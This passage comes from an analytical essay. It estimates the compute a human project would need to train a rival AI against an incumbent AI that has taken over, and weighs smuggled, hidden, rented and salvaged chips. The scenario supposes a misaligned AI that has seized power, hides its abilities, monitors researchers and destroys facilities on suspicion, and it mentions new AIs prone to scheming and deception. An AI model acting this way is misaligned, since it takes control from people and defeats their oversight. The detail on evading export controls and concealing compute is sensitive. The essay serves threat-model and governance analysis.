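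Some of the compute for safety work may already be included in the overhead of three to five times, since AI companies do safety work as part of their research, so adding all of it again would count some of it twice. But those companies can correct or withdraw a faulty model after release, while the project might have to give its AI a lot of freedom to act immediately. It would be prudent to reserve enough chips and time to repeat the full run at least once.

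### How many copies the project could run

A trained model needs chips to run. The Pro version of *DeepSeek-V4* takes up 865 GB, so eleven H100s could store its weights with 15 GB to spare. That isn't enough for useful work, because the model also has to store intermediate results for every token it reads or writes, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of each conversation.

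aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) gives a practical example. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, and a server with eight B200s has 1.5 terabytes of memory on its chips. The model fits, but there is no room for the KV cache, so aistack had to use a server with eight of the larger B300s. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two ordinary servers with eight H100s each are a sensible minimum. They leave about 415 GB free, which goes a long way because the model's KV cache for very long texts is only a tenth the size of its predecessor's.

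At 16 chips per instance, the baseline cluster of 1,500 H100s could run about 94 instances of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An incumbent with 1.5 million H100e, as many as today's largest known data centre has, could run about 94,000.

Each instance can handle several requests at once. To produce a token, the chips have to fetch the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, the chips fetch each weight once and use it for all the waiting requests. A server with only one user therefore leaves most of its capacity unused. The memory left for KV caches and the delay each user will accept limit how many requests an instance can batch.

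On coding tasks, aistack ran 16 sessions at once with Kimi K3 and 24 with GLM-5.2, each on a server with eight chips. Eight B200s have roughly the rated speed of the 16 H100s in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro instance, so the same range is a fair first guess:

| | Project with 1,500 H100s | Incumbent with 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 94,000 |
| Sessions at once | 1,500 to 2,250 | 1.5 to 2.25 million |
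| Full-time workers with the same weekly hours | 6,300 to 9,500 | 6.3 to 9.5 million |

The last row uses a conversion from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), in which an agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours a week as a full-time employee. The conversion doesn't account for speed or quality, and an agent can be much faster than a person and also much worse.

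The project would therefore have the working hours of a large company, more than one might expect from 94 instances. However, sharing hardware would slow its agents. With 16 sessions running, Kimi K3 took a median of 38 minutes per task, about eight times as long as Claude Code, aistack's comparison system. An incumbent with spare chips could give each copy more hardware and react much faster.

Different software or shorter conversations could change the number of sessions per instance severalfold. That would affect both sides about equally, so the incumbent would still have about a thousand times as many copies if it ran the same model on similar chips. But it would probably run a larger model, which needs more chips per copy. It would also need some copies to manage factories, so not all of them would be free to deal with the project.

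Newer chips could make the gap wider than the H100e totals imply. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its rated computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing power could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, but a project with old H100s would get none of this improvement.

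The difference is even greater when electricity is the limit. *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Nvidia's finding that its GB300 systems produced 15 times as many tokens per megawatt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claims up to another thirtyfold gain for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Both figures come from Nvidia's own tests and may show its chips at their best. Even a much smaller gain would let an incumbent that controlled the factories run many more copies without building more power stations.

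### More training or more thinking

The project would have to divide its chips between improving the counter-AI and using it. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the total over the model's life is:

lifetime compute = active parameters × (6 × training tokens + 2 × tokens processed in use)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens, and running it would take more compute than pre-training did once it had processed 96 trillion tokens. Measured in chip-hours, running it would overtake pre-training sooner, because chips have a lower utilisation when they run a model than when they train one. Koparkar cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat. A project that expected a long campaign might do better with a smaller model trained on more text, which would take more compute to train to the same ability but less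 to run.

Longer thinking can partly replace training, but it reduces the number of problems the project can work on at once. In Hex, a player with a tenth of its opponent's training compute needed about 15 times as much compute per move to keep up. If the same ratio held here, a project with 1,500 sessions could keep up on only about 100 problems at a time. The incumbent could also think for longer, and on many more problems. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of thinking may be possible only on large clusters, which are the hardest to hide.

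Many separate attempts may be a better use of the chips when the project can check the answers. If one attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,500 attempts would produce at least one success about 78% of the time. The project could use repeated attempts to search a downloaded copy of some software for flaws, since a program can test whether each attack works and the incumbent need not know about the failures. Repeated attempts would not help with persuading someone or attacking a live system, where the first failure could give the project away.

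## Whether the true minimum could be far lower

All the estimates so far assume that the project would train its AI roughly as companies train language models today. The human brain learns to do science and run companies without a data centre. A very different method might therefore need far fewer chips, though it is unclear whether anyone could find one.

### What the brain's example implies

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing speed. The method he finds most convincing counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect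 of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The higher figure comes partly from physics. The brain has a limited energy supply, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computing the brain could be doing.

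These figures describe running a brain, not training one. To estimate training, we can multiply the speed by a billion seconds, or about 32 years of life:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Learning over a billion seconds (FLOP) | H100s for one year | Compared with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | about 1 | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 80 | 11% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 11 times |
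| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 80 million | about 100,000 times |

The chip counts assume 40% utilisation, as before. On the middle estimate, 80 H100s running for a year could give an AI a human lifetime of learning. But the plausible range runs from one chip to 8,000, and Carlsmith says his numbers "should be held lightly".

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with about nine times as much compute as the middle estimate. If that estimate is right, the model falls short because of its training method, and more chips would only compensate for that. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a similar range for 30 years of learning, 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and points out that neural networks trained with that much compute already have much, but not all, of human intelligence.

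The same essay suggests that memory traffic may be a better measure than arithmetic. A brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing, whereas a GPU fetches it from separate memory, hundreds of times more slowly than it does arithmetic. The essay puts the brain's lifetime memory traffic at 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so fetching 10²⁴ bytes would take nearly 10,000 of them a year. Batching would cut that number, but only if the new method could learn from many experiences at once, which a brain doesn't do.

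### Byrnes's case for a cheaper algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the boldest case for a low minimum. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers haven't yet discovered. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He believes it starts out almost random and gets nearly all its knowledge from learning.

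The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared them for any of these specifically, so the brain must contain a very general way of learning. Byrnes concludes that an AI with a similar learning algorithm could teach itself a new field without anyone collecting data or designing exercises for it.

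In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates that AGI would need at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, starting from Carlsmith's method but choosing numbers near the bottom of each range. He expects the real figure to be lower, because a program could use the brain's method without imitating its cells. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled on a PC a thousand times as fast, but ordinary emulators, which skipped unimportant details, played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

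Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a PC with one of these cards could run a human-speed AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years refining the algorithm.

He thinks a card like this might also be enough for training. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work, so one card running at human speed would need 20 years. A project with only six months would need about 40 cards, and its AI would have to learn 40 times as fast as a child. That might work for reading but would be harder for anything the AI had to learn by acting in the physical world.

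Byrnes doesn't expect gradual improvements to language models to lead there. In his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that their core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself. He takes this as a sign that researchers get close to a method's limits soon after adopting it. A new method would therefore make a sudden difference and then need little refinement. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

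One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can stay undiscovered for a long time. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone a fortune.

Byrnes also predicts that language models will never be able to found and run a large company unaided. The argument from the brain doesn't depend on this prediction, because even if language models can eventually do everything people can, there could still be a way to do it with much less compute.

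### What a lifetime of learning leaves out

Much of the brain's training may have happened through evolution, over a vast number of earlier lives. If so, the estimate above counts only the last stage, which is one lifetime of learning. A project that had to supply a thousand lifetimes of learning would need 80,000 H100s for a year instead of 80.

Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as how the brain's areas are connected, but thinks a small team of programmers could work them out by trial and error. Although the genome limits how much information they would have to find, it doesn't limit how many trials they would need, and they might be able to evaluate some settings only after a full run. At 80 H100-years per run, 200 such trials would use 16,000 H100-years, more than 20 times the baseline.

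Byrnes puts the brain's ratio of training compute to a year of running compute at about 20. He contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, apparently based on language models, that training an AI could take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. For an AI that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, training at that ratio would take roughly a billion H100-years. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference. One suggestion is that people die too early, and that a brain of our size could keep learning usefully for millions of years.

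Memory could raise the requirement too. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, even if a single GPU could do the arithmetic. That is close to the size of the baseline cluster. Byrnes disagrees, but he has raised his estimate of how much an adult brain stores from at most 10 gigabytes to at most 100, partly because of a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his odds the same, although 100 gigabytes is about four times what an RTX 4090 holds.

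The biggest gap is that nobody has the algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and Byrnes himself calls the simulations based on them toys. His figure of 30 person-years covers only the work after the new method is already producing impressive results. He doesn't say how much work it would take to reach that point, and people have been trying for decades.

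Critics also doubt that the last stage would be so short. Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably combines many separate improvements. Researchers who had found half of them would have an AI that worked but needed far too much compute, and they could run it on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, for a year or more before anyone got it to run on a gaming card. Go programs took years to improve from good amateur play to beating the best professionals. Byrnes replies that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice the progress until it was nearly complete.

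We can't settle by argument whether the true minimum is far lower, and the project couldn't predict when anyone would find a better algorithm. It might reasonably ask a few researchers to look for one, since small experiments need few chips, but relying on them to succeed would be reckless.

### How low the proposed treaty limits go

Treaty proposals give another indication of how small a dangerous run might be. The strictest limits come from the international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI):

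| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | H100s that would reach it in 180 days | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | 160 | Slightly below the compute of near-leading models in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 16 | Governments can't recall published weights, but they can prevent large changes to them |
| Official approval and monitoring | 10²² | about 2 | Models this small have seemed harmless, and hobbyists wouldn't reach the limit by accident |

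The proposal's cap of 16 H100e on unsupervised clusters fits these limits. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach the highest. Few private individuals own that many. A lower cap would also be harder to enforce, because data centres with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

The ban on new runs begins at the same amount of compute as the middle estimate for a human lifetime of learning. This is a coincidence, since Scher and colleagues based their limit on existing models, not the brain, so neither number is evidence for the other.

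Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give specific limits. Of the other three with limits, one would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two would ban it above 10²⁷. Reaching the lower of these limits in 180 days would take about 1,600 H100s, and reaching the higher would take about 160,000. Across all four proposals, the limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

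DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used about nine times the MIRI limit. Anyone can download that model, and it has not led to an AI takeover. The limit is best understood as a safety margin, and 160 H100s as an amount of hardware that might be dangerous one day, rather than an amount that would probably produce a successful counter-AI.

The proposal would restrict research in addition to these limits, partly because an improvement can arrive all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also say that a different approach to AI would probably need much less compute, and that their proposed agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded. Barnett calls such a breakthrough more speculative than ordinary progress but almost impossible to reverse. An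 incumbent AI would find it as hard as a government would to erase a widely copied algorithm.

### The argument over AI 2040

A similar disagreement followed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

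One critic objected that controls on large data centres would not be enough, because researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that needed only modest hardware. This critic wants to limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make it a serious crime to pass it on. The AI Futures Project answered that its plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that it would consider harsher measures with enough political support. But it would rather have developers publish their methods, and worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

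One supporter of the plan thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find such an algorithm, since about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale. That figure covers improvements to known methods, so it is decent evidence that large clusters will remain useful for language models in the near future, but weak evidence about a method nobody has tried.

Other critics would rather destroy the chip factories, because they think governments are better at controlling machines than ideas. The AI Futures Project replied that in a world with few chips, a secret group with 100,000 of them could gain a decisive lead by improving its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold. After a takeover, however, the incumbent would have both the chips and the secrecy.

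### A cheap algorithm for both sides

Suppose somebody does find a much more efficient algorithm. The incumbent could use it too, with far more chips. If strength depends on compute as it does in Hex, and the new algorithm makes each chip k times as effective, then:

incumbent's Elo lead = 500 × log₁₀[(k × incumbent's compute) ÷ (k × project's compute)]

The two k's cancel out, so an incumbent that trains with a thousand times as much compute leads by 1,500 points however good the algorithm is, and the project wins about one game in 5,600. A discovery that lets the project train a superhuman AI in a basement also lets the incumbent train a much better one.

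The result changes if ability levels off. Suppose that more training stops helping at the level the incumbent has already reached, so a better algorithm adds nothing to its strength. The project's chance of winning a game would then be:

| Efficiency gain, available to both sides | If ability keeps rising | If the incumbent is already at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 times | 0.02% | 0.3% |
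| 100 times | 0.02% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.02% | 50% |

In strategy or research, an incumbent may be far from the limit of possible performance. Even at that limit, it would still have far more copies than the rival, so a rival with an even chance in a single contest would not have an even chance overall.

An algorithm that needs little compute could also help with tasks that require only a fixed level of skill. Byrnes argues that an AI that could do science like von Neumann could probably create a deadly pandemic, however capable the AIs in big data centres were. This is his reply to people who say that small AIs won't matter because large ones will always be smarter. He also doubts that powerful institutions would use their AIs to prevent such a pandemic, since they often neglect dangers they could reduce.

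This is less encouraging for the project than it sounds, because a pandemic would kill people but leave the incumbent's machines running. To hurt the incumbent, a small AI would have to attack computers, factories or power supplies, which the incumbent would probably protect better than governments protect the public from disease.

An efficient enough algorithm would, though, take away an important advantage the incumbent gets from controlling the factories. The project would no longer need new chips, because the ones already in people's homes would be enough. Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to gamers. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and the incumbent would have to find and stop all of them.

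But each of those groups could make a misaligned AI by mistake. Byrnes expects the new systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models, so safety work would be harder even though training would be easier. The project might then face thousands of hostile AIs in addition to the incumbent.

Much would depend on who found the algorithm first. If early versions needed a large cluster, as Byrnes's critics expect, the incumbent could use them long before the project could. It could also set millions of copies of itself searching for the algorithm. Byrnes thinks a university group or a startup could get there first, because people do far more tinkering on small machines than on large ones. That may be true today, but an incumbent could do its own tinkering and watch everyone else's. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have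 the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a capable AI to monitor.

If the project did find the new learning algorithm first, it would keep its lead only while the algorithm stayed secret. Even after learning of it, the incumbent might hesitate to use it, because that would mean training a new system with no guarantee that this successor shared its goals. The incumbent might wait until it could solve that problem, which would give the project some time. But the project would have to solve the same problem for its own AI, with far fewer chips for testing.

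## The total requirement and the ways of obtaining chips

The project can't plan around an algorithm nobody has discovered, but it can compare that possibility with goals that today's methods could reach. For each goal, the total is:

total chips = chips for the final run × overhead × dispersal

Overhead covers experiments and failed attempts. A factor of 3 to 5 seems reasonable if the project copies a known recipe, and 5 to 10 if it has to go beyond every open model. The dispersal factor is 1 if all the chips are in one place, and about 1.6 if the project scatters them and gets the 63% efficiency that Pluralis achieved. The low totals below use the favourable end of every range, and the high totals use the unfavourable end.

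| Goal | H100s for the final run (180 days) | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a cheap new algorithm | 3 to 160 | 10 | 2,600 |
| Giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro one more round of post-training | 80 to 150 | 320 | 1,200 |
| Reproducing DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,500 | 4,500 | 12,000 |
| Matching an incumbent 4 months ahead of it | 4,000 to 6,000 | 20,000 | 96,000 |
| Matching an incumbent one year ahead | 23,000 to 76,000 | 115,000 | 1.2 million |
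| Matching an incumbent two years ahead | 340,000 to 3.8 million | 1.7 million | 61 million |

Estimates for a new algorithm range from Byrnes's 40 gaming cards, about as fast as three H100s by his figures, to Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human lifetime of learning. Since nobody knows what the algorithm would be, its overhead could be anywhere from 3 to 10. The table omits an algorithm at the top of Carlsmith's range because it would need a lot of compute.

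Memory sets the minimum number of chips for post-training. The project needs 320 chips to hold the model while training it, which is more than the 240 given by three times 80. One more round of post-training may not improve the model much, and ten times as much post-training could take as much compute as reproducing the model from scratch. Reproducing the model makes sense mainly if the project suspects that someone has tampered with the weights.

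The last three rows assume that the incumbent does not improve during the run. If it kept improving at today's pace, closing a four-month lead would take 70,000 to 620,000 chips, and closing a one-year lead would take 430,000 to 8.4 million. Closing a two-year lead would take at least 6.5 million chips, around half of all the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

These numbers are large but not outlandish for the industry. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and experts think a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030.

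A project that only wanted to beat the incumbent in one domain might need much less compute. If the results from Go carried over, it could divide the last three rows by about 4 to 20, which would reduce the requirement against a one-year lead to between 6,000 and 300,000 chips. But the Go attackers could practise against their target as often as they liked, and the project probably couldn't.

### The assumption that matters most

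| Assumption | Range | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent's lead | 4 months to 2 years | 90 to 680 times |
| Whether the project knows the incumbent's methods (one-year lead) | Yes or no | 3 to 10 times |
| Yearly catch-up progress, if the project starts a year later and the goal is fixed | 3 to 20 times | 7 times |
| Whether the incumbent improves during the run | No or yes | 4 to 7 times |
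| Overhead | 3 to 10 | 3 times |
| Utilisation | 40% to 18% | 2 times |
| Dispersal | 1 to 1.6 | 1.6 times |

The project's estimate depends far more on the incumbent's lead than on anything else. Getting overhead, utilisation and dispersal all wrong in the same direction would throw the estimate off by a factor of about twelve, while mistaking a two-year lead for a four-month one would throw it off by a factor of at least 90.

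The lead is also one of the hardest things to measure. The project could measure its own utilisation with a short test, but the incumbent would have good reason to hide its abilities. A reliable estimate of those abilities might therefore help the project more than another ten thousand chips.

Knowing the incumbent's methods would also reduce the number of chips needed to close a one-year lead, from between 115,000 and 1.2 million to between 38,000 and 120,000. A few engineers who had worked on the incumbent's predecessors could save the project more chips than it could obtain through most of the routes below.

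### What each route could supply

The yields are rough, and those for several routes come from a single example. Most of the power figures assume 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, the ratio at Colossus, but newer chips use less power for the same speed.

| Route | H100e | Chip quality | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research group's cluster | 1,000 to 2,000 | Recent, with fast links | Up to 3 MW |
| One of the largest data centres | 200,000 to 1.5 million | Recent, with fast links | 300 MW or more |
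| A government's hidden stockpile | 12,000 to 220,000 | Mixed | 18 to 330 MW |
| One very large smuggling scheme | 110,000 to 140,000 | Mostly B200s | 170 to 210 MW |
| 130,000 gaming cards | about 31,000 | Little memory, slow links | 60 MW for the cards alone |
| Renting, per $100 million | about 9,000 | Recent, with fast links | Supplied by the owner |
| Salvage, per 10,000 old A100s | about 3,000 | Old, partly worn out | 8 MW |
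| Small-scale fabrication | Practically none | Decades behind | – |

**Chips already owned.** The first row is based on the clusters used to train Marin and A.X K2. Either cluster could run another round of post-training, but neither could reproduce DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 180 days with a normal allowance for experiments.

To get more than that, the project would probably need the owner of a large data centre on its side. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could require their owners to declare. The other 1% would have been 120,000 to 160,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It would belong to many different owners, so although all of it together seems enough to close a four-month lead, a project that persuaded one in ten owners would have only 12,000 to 16,000.

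A tenth of Colossus would provide 20,000 chips, already wired together in one building, which matches the low estimate of the total needed to close a four-month lead. One of the largest sites, used in full, could close a one-year lead if the incumbent made no further progress. No single site could close a two-year lead, except perhaps Colossus 2 if the low estimate for that lead turned out to be slightly too high.

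Electricity would also become a problem. Epoch AI estimates that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, allowing for future gains in efficiency. New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average. At the same efficiency, the high total for a two-year lead would need almost 17 gigawatts.

**Hidden stockpiles.** The number of chips in a stockpile can be a misleading measure of its computing power. The think tank IFP describes a pending export of more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to Chinese technology companies. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so these chips would equal roughly 200,000 H100e. Nvidia designed them mainly for inference, so they would be more useful for running the counter-AI than for training it. The range in the table comes from a model of what a government could hide, which the next part of this section explains.

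**Smuggled chips.** The best-studied case is the flow of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. For one of the first estimates, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock had about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

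Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates. The first started from chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and allowed for undiscovered cases. The second used CNAS's method of multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, close enough to suggest that neither method is wildly wrong, although both draw on some of the same reporting. The table compares the combined result with the CNAS estimate and one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

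| H100e smuggled into China | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. The smuggled chips have improved. In 2024, about 83% were H100s or H200s and most of the rest were older, while in 2025 around half were the faster B200s or B300s.

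About 660,000 H100e would be enough to close a one-year lead on most assumptions, but they did not all go to one buyer. Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the reported total of 282,000 H100e, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Ordinary dealers work on a much smaller scale. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another order, by a broker, was for 2,400 chips and cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 4,500 chips needed to reproduce DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost $225 million.

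Typical shipments may be smaller still. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025 with a total value of $13.4 million. That sum would buy about 430 H100s at the 2025 price, just enough for one more round of post-training.

All these figures are probably too high for the scenario, because smugglers divert new chips that a factory has sold, and an incumbent that owned the factories could stop selling. The project could then only get chips already in circulation, from people who might want to keep them.

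**Consumer graphics cards.** Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023. If all their owners joined, and the cards did as well as the machines in the Pluralis run, they would provide about as much useful computing as 31,000 H100s. A more realistic 10,000 volunteers would provide about as much as 2,400 H100s. Many more gaming cards exist, but most have too little memory to take part.

Phones and ordinary laptops are a worse source of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. It also puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. That is consistent with Covenant-72B, which used about a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute, and even that run used data-centre chips.

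**Rented capacity.** Renting an H100 for 180 days at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $10,800. At that rate, reproducing DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost $49 million to $130 million, and closing a four-month lead would cost $220 million to $1 billion. Renting is much cheaper than buying smuggled chips, and the chips' owner supplies the power, cooling and repairs.

The price applies only if somebody has chips to spare. Even Moonshot ran short of chips in July 2026, so tens of thousands might be hard to find at any price after a takeover. Outside the five largest owners, which include the major cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, there would have been 3.5 to 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, but that includes chips in China and chips their owners needed. A project that rents also depends on a cloud provider that could end the contract halfway through the run.

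**Salvage.** Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Ten thousand discarded A100s would be about enough to complete the baseline pre-training run in 90 days. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many discarded chips are available. Salvaged chips would have less working life left, and the project might have to rebuild the servers and network around them.

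**Small-scale fabrication.** An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. If a small laboratory could make transistors 100 times as wide and 100 times as long, it would fit 8 million on a chip of the same size, about as many as a home computer's processor had in the late 1990s. Matching the transistor count of one H100 would take 10,000 of these chips, and they would run more slowly and use far more power. The project could make spare parts this way, such as simple control circuits, but not accelerators.

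Together, the routes could plausibly supply enough chips for further training, and probably enough to reproduce a leading open model. Closing even a four-month lead would take an existing data centre, a very large stockpile or a great deal of money. No route except recapturing the factories looks likely to close a two-year lead.

### What a government could hide

The most detailed public model of a secret AI project is "Covert AI Projects", a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The supplement estimates that China could keep back chips amounting to between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating, if China started a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the rules competently.

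The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later. That is a small share of the about 200 million H100e that exist in the scenario in 2029, when the agreement begins. The same percentages of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would give roughly 12,000 to 220,000, the range in the table of routes.

In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e. The group expects it to advance slowly because the rest of the world has 400 times as many chips and uses about half of them for AI research. The plan also deliberately widens that gap. The agreement lets computing power grow while holding back research on algorithms, because new algorithms tend to leak to secret projects and new chips don't.

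Under the equation from Whitfill and colleagues, a project with a two-hundredth of the research compute would discover new methods at 0.5% to 8% of the normal speed if doubling the compute for experiments makes progress 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In the same model, a project whose stock of chips never grew would eventually stop improving.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that inspectors in the scenario can trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text, so he isn't an independent judge of it.

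One critic objected that this underestimates what a secret project could do with a better algorithm. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's compute is right, 1.5 million H100e could run at least half a million human-speed minds, and the project could give them decades of experience in months. The group replied that compute is the safer thing to let grow because it doesn't spread by itself. That reason explains the plan's design, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough inside the secret project.

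The numbers are also uncertain. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and could improve the analysis a good deal. Timewell (2026) found that the group was still correcting its supplements in late September, so the figures may change again.

A government preparing to break a treaty would have a large advantage over the project. It could buy chips legally for a year beforehand, install them on its own territory, guard them with its own police, and run them on electricity from its own power stations. The project would begin after the takeover, possibly with none of these advantages. For a group without a government behind it, 220,000 H100e is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

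The project would also face a different opponent. Under a treaty, inspectors need convincing evidence before their government will act, and acting could mean years of diplomacy, whereas an incumbent AI could destroy a building on suspicion. The treaty holds everyone else's AI below an agreed level, so a cheat only has to exceed a limit that rises slowly. The project would be trying to catch up with an opponent that has no such limit, and it would lack the published research that the treaty guarantees.

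The comparison does offer some hope, because the project might inherit a few hundred thousand H100e after the takeover if one government had already hidden them from another. The project would need help from the government that hid them, and the incumbent would have to be unaware of them.

### How a fixed stock wears out

However the project got its chips, it probably couldn't replace the ones that broke. Meta's largest Llama 3 run gives a rough idea of how fast that would happen. It had one unexpected interruption per 2,100 chip-days, or about 0.17 per chip each year. Restarting the machine solves some of these problems, while others ruin a chip. If s is the share that ruin one, then:

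chips left = starting chips × e^(−0.17 × s × years)

Nobody outside Meta knows what s was, so the table gives three possibilities:

| Share of interruptions that ruin a chip | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Half | 92% | 77% | 65% |
| All | 84% | 60% | 42% |

Chip losses are easy to plan for in a 180-day training run, because even in the worst case the project would need only about 9% more chips at the start. They are harder to plan for when running the counter-AI afterwards, because a campaign could last for years. To have 1,500 working chips after five years, the project might have to begin with 3,600.

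The failures would also be scattered across many servers. If half of all interruptions ruined a chip, only about half of the project's eight-chip servers would still be complete after a year, and in the worst case only a quarter would be. Technicians could build complete servers from broken ones, probably the most dependable use of salvage, but only if the parts were compatible and the project's sites were close enough to exchange them.

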